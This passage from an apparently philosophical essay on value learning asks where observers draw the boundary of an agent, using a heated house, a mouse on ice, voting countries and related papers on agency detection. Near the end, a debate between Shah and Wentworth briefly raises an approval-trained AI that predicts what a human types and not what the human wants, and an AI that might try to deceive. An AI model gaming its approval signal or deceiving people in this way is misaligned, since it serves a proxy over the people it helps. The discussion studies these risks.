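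If A and B are distinct, the prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in each, so the squared gap is 0.25 and the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. This guarantee is useless because rewards are never below zero. If A and B are one situation, the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. The program is identical in both cases, and its average reward is 0.5. Jiang concedes that nothing can go wrong when there is only one action, and uses the example only to show that the analysis is inconsistent.

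The remedy is an analysis that describes situations only by the program's predictions for them and averages over data the program could naturally collect. A prediction of 0.5 then counts as valid under either boundary because it matches the average reward, and the guarantee is 0.5 under both. Jiang doesn't want theorists to give up the older kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier.

These optimal values are forecasts of a known reward, which stays the same wherever the analyst draws the boundary. An observer trying to infer a reward from this agent's behaviour would learn nothing under either boundary, because an agent with only one available action behaves the same way whatever it values. Moving the boundary therefore changes the optimal values but does not narrow down the inferred reward, though it does affect whether a reward can depend on A and B separately.

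For the same reason, the remedy doesn't help with inferred rewards. It requires measuring the average reward, and the household in the heating example has no rewards that an observer can record and average.

Jiang's discussion of learning from demonstrations is closer to the problem of inferring values. In an invented version of one of its examples, a contestant guesses which of two doors hides a prize, and can first pull a lever that puts the prize behind the left door nine times in ten. An expert who can see through the doors wins every time and has no reason to pull the lever. A learner who can't see through them and copies the expert by ignoring the lever will win only half the time. An observer who wrongly assumed that the expert couldn't see through the doors would take the untouched lever as a sign that the expert didn't much care about winning.

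Assumptions about what the agent can see also affect how good a planner it appears to be. Jiang describes an extreme boundary that includes the outcome of every random event in a game in the starting state. A perfect planner would then have to play as if it knew each dice roll in advance. For example, suppose a card player folds a weak hand when the next card would have won the round. Folding was right given what the player could see. If the analyst assumes the player saw the order of the deck, the same fold is either a blunder or evidence that the player wanted to lose.

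### Simplicity over boundary, planner and reward together

Simplicity didn't separate sensible planner-reward pairs from degenerate ones when the boundary was fixed. An observer might do better by looking for the shortest description of the boundary, planner and reward together. Perhaps the sensible account of a person is short only when the boundary is in the right place, in which case the search would find both the boundary and the reward.

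Armstrong and Mindermann's argument extends easily to this case. Suppose $(b, p, R)$ is the simplest explanation that fits. The short programs that turn $(p, R)$ into a degenerate pair, or into its negative, can copy $b$ unchanged. So whichever boundary the search selects, the degenerate pairs with that boundary are almost as simple as $(b, p, R)$ in any language that makes these steps easy, and the search still can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

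The search is not much better at selecting the boundary. If a description has to reproduce only the agent's policy, the shortest will belong to something like a doorstop, whose policy is to stay where it is. A fairer contest would require the description to cover the environment as well. But then the total length hardly depends on the boundary, because whatever the observer takes out of the agent has to go into the environment. Write $W$ for a complete description of the system and $p_b$ for the planner that returns $\pi_b$ whatever the reward. A program that has $W$ and $b$ can work out both sides of the line, so

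$$K_L(b, M_b, p_b, 0) \le K_L(W) + K_L(b) + c$$

for some constant $c$ that depends on the language. Conversely, any complete explanation contains enough to reassemble $W$, so none can be much shorter than $K_L(W)$. Every boundary that is easy to describe therefore has an explanation close to the shortest possible, in which the agent wants nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention proposals to limit the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone. These fail because the zero reward is minimally complex and the greedy planner is nearly so. Limiting the complexity of the boundary would also fail, since the degenerate planner-reward pairs don't change the boundary.

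Critics of the original argument would again reply that the sensible explanation may be a few bits shorter than its rivals, and that this difference can matter a great deal. The reply has some force, but some of those bits are now needed to describe the boundary. "Everything inside the thermostat's casing" may well take fewer bits than "the person, but not their reluctance to get up", and there is no reason to expect the wants that matter to lie inside the boundary that is easiest to describe.

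The shortest description of the heated house probably just lists the dial setting, the nine units per degree and the leak through the walls. It doesn't need to label the thermostat as environment, planner or reward, and any of these labels would add only a few bits. A short description of a person might well include something that looks like a goal, but it would also include many other components, and somebody would still have to decide which of them a helper should serve and which it should compensate for.

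## Whether experiments, simplicity or convention can settle the boundary

The shortest description of the heated house didn't need to label anything in it as an agent. An experiment might do better, because an observer who interferes with a system can get evidence that isn't in the record. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding agents this way, and defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

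### Changing what an action does

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

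If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3, so it goes right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left once it learns this over repeated trials. It would also switch if instead the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times out of four, because aiming left would then usually take it right.

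Further experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose its worst option would behave the same way, so without that assumption the experiments show only that the cheese matters to the mouse.

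Kenton and colleagues also consider a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, they hold that a learned AI policy that no longer changes generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

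In the constructed house, the person would pass this test, since they would turn the dial down or switch the system off once they noticed the cold. The person and thermostat together would also pass, but only because the person adapts. The experiment excludes only the thermostat by itself, which leaves at least three candidates with different wants: a person who may want 18 °C, a composite agent that wants 20 °C and dislikes using fuel, and a thermostat with its designers, who presumably wanted to sell thermostats.

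A stricter observer could require the optimal response to every change, as the proof does. The composite agent would fail that test, because the room would still settle below 20 °C if heat became free and nobody touched the dial. But few people would pass it either.

Passing the test shows that the person adapts, but it doesn't reveal their reward. Suppose an engineer fits a thermostat that supplies four units of heat per degree instead of nine, and tells the person. The room now averages 0.8 times the dial setting, so someone who wants 18 °C and ignores fuel turns the dial to 22.5. Someone with an ideal of 36 °C and $k = 1$ does the same, as does anyone else whose reward fitted the old setting, so the experiment rules out none of these rewards.

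Armstrong's button-pressing machine H follows the same rule whatever its presses cause, so H alone fails the test. This supports the reader who compared it to a retractable pen. We don't know whether brain regions would pass, because the imaging studies of impatience recorded a region's activity without changing its effects.

### The observer's choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues say openly that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. The designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. Leaving out one variable changes what the method finds:

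| Variables included | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | A particular thermometer |

They consider all three reasonable. But a helper who acted on the last row would keep making Fahrenheit thermometers after everyone had switched to Celsius.

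Their advice on choosing variables is mostly practical. For instance, an observer should know how to measure each one and how to intervene on it. They also advise including the aspects of the world "that we are concerned with", so the observer's concerns affect the result before any experiment begins.

The method also merges agents that share a goal. When a robot is helping a human and both have the same reward, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it. The method would also merge five friends on the invented fruit farm if each counted the others' pay and effort equally with their own.

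### When two boundaries both pass

Some learning programs have two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that takes the action with the highest prediction. If each part is an agent, the critic wants accurate predictions and the actor wants high ones, so neither wants the reward itself. (The impatient brain region was somewhat like the critic, because a reward for accuracy best explained its signals.) If the two parts together are one agent, that agent wants the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate and say the single-agent one is just less detailed.

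Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a formal argument for the single-agent description. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational predicts what it does, including under interventions. To test this, the observer translates interventions on the parts into interventions on the whole. For every intervention translated, the detailed and simpler descriptions must predict the same outcomes with the same probabilities. They prove that this holds for an actor and critic making a single decision, and that the combined agent maximises the reward.

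So experiments can support two boundaries at once, with a different reward for each. The choice of interventions in the dictionary also matters. The reward fitted to the whole workshop predicts how output responds to a tax on sales but not to a minimum piece rate. An observer who wants to keep treating the workshop as one agent can leave pay laws out of the dictionary, or translate them as changes to the workshop's reward. Jørgensen and colleagues think that any further restrictions on the dictionary have to come from the context.

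They can still exclude some groups. Roughly, if none of the parts behind a supposed decision would ever change how it responds, and the simpler description preserves all the information available to that decision, then the whole isn't an agent in any interesting sense. This excludes objects such as a doorstop or half of a stapler.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how much a group resembles one agent, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and simulated taxes or campaigns changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution. The researchers then tried to predict each country's new level by treating the country as an agent with a reward of a preset form. They compared these predictions with a baseline that ignored the taxes and campaigns:

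- Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the error fell by 95.0%.
- When the median vote won, it fell by 88.6%.
- When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it rose by 9.3%.

Whether citizens form something very like a single agent can therefore depend on the voting rule, much as the workshop's behaviour depended on the contract. But the percentages also depend on the preset form of the reward, and a more flexible form might have fitted the random rule better.

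### Goal-seeker or device

Orseau and colleagues use simplicity to decide whether a system is an agent. The observer describes it once as a device, which reacts to its inputs by a rule, and once as an agent, which pursues a goal and usually picks the best action. If the observer starts out giving each description a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

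Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed outputs given the inputs, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is the same probability averaged over possible devices.

One experiment compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the first, the triangle was a device that reacted only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Under the second, it was an agent that wanted to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, its path was much more probable under the device description. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would have been even less likely to take that route.

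On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards a different one. The observer classified it as an agent if goals were allowed to change along the way, and as a device if not. Someone observing a person whose behaviour changes after a drink must also choose whether to allow the person's goals to change.

The thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the room close to the setting". For the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, the goal description is much simpler. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead, but describing it mechanically would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Kenton and colleagues' definition would generally not count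 the same network as an agent once its training was over.

They also criticise the simplicity comparison itself. It considers only what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe might pass. Their second criticism is that a system with only a few possible behaviours already has such a short description that adding a goal can't shorten it. This applies to the person in the heated house, whose whole policy for the winter is "set the dial to 20". The composite agent's rule for supplying heat is about as long as its fitted reward, which puts it on the borderline with the thermostat. So the comparison makes the person look more like a device than the whole household, even though the person is the only part of the household that wants anything.

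Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so somebody has to draw the boundary first. An observer can't try several boundaries and keep the one with the highest probability, because the probabilities are of different data. With one boundary, the observer calculates the probability of a dial setting, and with another, the probability of the heat supplied each day.

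They also accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior beliefs. If the observer weights descriptions purely by length, any agent can also be described as a device containing a program that interprets goals, with a somewhat longer description. To limit this, they suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run.

Other formal methods also start from a system that someone has already picked out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a goal predicts a set of decisions, but the observer has to specify which variables are the decisions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and acting optimally on them, but it starts from a model of the system whose inputs are already defined.

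*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) looks for boundaries in data. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates an object from its surroundings. Once an observer knows the values of these variables, the state of the inside gives no further information about the outside. According to the paper, most work on Markov blankets assumes where they are. Finding them automatically would be useful, but the heated house has more than one. The dial reading separates the person from the thermostat, while the heat supplied and the room temperature separate both of them from the walls and the weather.

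### Whether agency is relative to the observer

Abel and colleagues think this kind of choice is unavoidable. They argue that all four commitments behind calling something an agent are arbitrary, including what counts as adapting. A fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if adapting means changing its response to the same input. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, likewise conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

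Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose a measurable condition. *Reactive* systems turn inputs into outputs without memory. *Stateful* systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. *Adaptive* systems change their own rules as a result of their past activity. Kagan and colleagues hold that only adaptive systems can be agents, though being adaptive isn't enough by itself. Thermostats and H aren't adaptive, so they don't meet the condition.

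However, their classification also depends on the boundary. They list on/off thermostats as reactive but "bang-bang" thermostats as stateful, although bang-bang control also means switching something fully on or off. As with McCarthy's and Dennett's thermostats, the difference may be where the on-off state is stored. A thermostat that stores it in its own casing is stateful, but if the furnace stores it, the thermostat may be merely reactive.

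Kagan and colleagues classify a system by the most complex processing anywhere inside it, so enlarging the boundary can never make a system fail their condition. A person with a thermostat counts as adaptive because the person is, and so does a person with a lectern. An observer can therefore use the condition to detect a boundary drawn too tightly, but not one drawn too widely. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy where systems sit inside other systems, which they say includes everything alive.

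*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different problem, an infinite regress. If a system needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, then that agent needs another to draw its own, and so on. The paper notes that a system might escape the regress by determining its own boundary, but the paper focuses on how a system initiates action. The regress seems harmless if drawing a boundary only means choosing what to describe, because an observer can choose to describe a thermostat without anyone first drawing a boundary around the observer.

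The same reply seems to answer much of Kagan and colleagues' objection. A person weighs more with a coat on than without it, but both weights are facts. Abel and colleagues anticipate that readers may see the boundary as different from the other three commitments, because moving it selects a different system. In the house, the person can want 18 °C while the household behaves like something that wants 20 °C. These statements are about different systems, so neither has to be a matter of perspective. But an installer still has to decide which statement to act on, and measuring either system more carefully won't help.

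### Leaving it to common sense

People rarely need a theory to tell a person from a thermostat. In the discussion of *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that AI systems would learn to do the same, because any system that can do useful tasks will need common sense. For example, someone who hears "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will guess the number of packets better if they don't take it literally. Toddlers are often too literal and learn not to be, and Shah saw no obvious reason why a learning algorithm couldn't learn that too. He thought two problems would remain: getting the system to use its common sense when it interprets instructions, and making sure it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

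Wentworth replied that the common sense useful for almost any task isn't enough to identify what humans value, and that systems won't learn the rest by default. Suppose developers train a system to choose the actions a human approves of, and the human gives approval by typing. The most accurate predictor would simulate a human at a keyboard in detail and predict what the human would type, which can differ from what the human wants. If typing was an inadequate way for people to express their values, predicting what they type would be inadequate too.

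Shah agreed about the most accurate predictor but didn't expect training to produce it, because predicting what somebody wants takes much less computation than simulating the whole room. He called this an empirical prediction and didn't claim that anyone could know in advance that it would work, or that it would hold for arbitrarily powerful systems. Wentworth accepted the position with those limits.

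Their agreement leaves open whether common sense gives a clear answer. It does for the heated house, where almost everyone would say that the person has wants and the thermostat doesn't. But people naturally say that a company wants to cut costs and that its workers want higher pay, so in the workshop common sense supports two boundaries. Common sense is also much better at identifying the person than at deciding what belongs to them. People can easily tell a friend from the friend's beer but still disagree about whether the drink changes what the friend wants, and a system that learned common sense perfectly would learn this disagreement too.

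### Prediction and whose values count

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame of reference, but suggest that Dennett's emphasis on usefulness could become a rule for choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. That rule is good for an observer who wants to forecast behaviour, but it can fail for a helper even when the predictions are perfect.

Suppose a country of three citizens chooses its pollution level by median vote. Their ideal levels are 4, 5 and 6, and each citizen's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and their ideal. The country chooses 5, so an observer who treats it as one agent infers an ideal of 5. Then the first citizen develops asthma, which lowers their ideal to 1. The median is still 5, and the observer correctly predicts that the country won't change its level. But the citizens' total loss is now 17 at a level of 5, and would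 be only 14 at a level of 4. A helper who served the country's inferred reward would leave the level at 5.

Whether an individual is an agent also doesn't determine whether its values count. It's easy to predict the Go network by treating it as something that wants to win, but few people would think they had wronged it by beating it. A completely paralysed person can't change their behaviour in response to anything, so an experimenter who could observe only behaviour would not identify them as an agent, yet what they want still matters. Kagan and colleagues make the related point that a brain is no less capable of agency when the body can't carry out its intentions. They also say that two systems that process information alike deserve the same description but not necessarily the same moral status.

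A helper therefore needs a moral reason for choosing whose values to serve, and can't get one from predictive success alone. Prediction still matters afterwards, because the helper has to know how the thermostat works to interpret what the person did with the dial. In the house, the installer could also ask the person whether they'd prefer 18 °C or 20 °C, but in the workshop someone would first have to decide whether to ask the owner or the worker.
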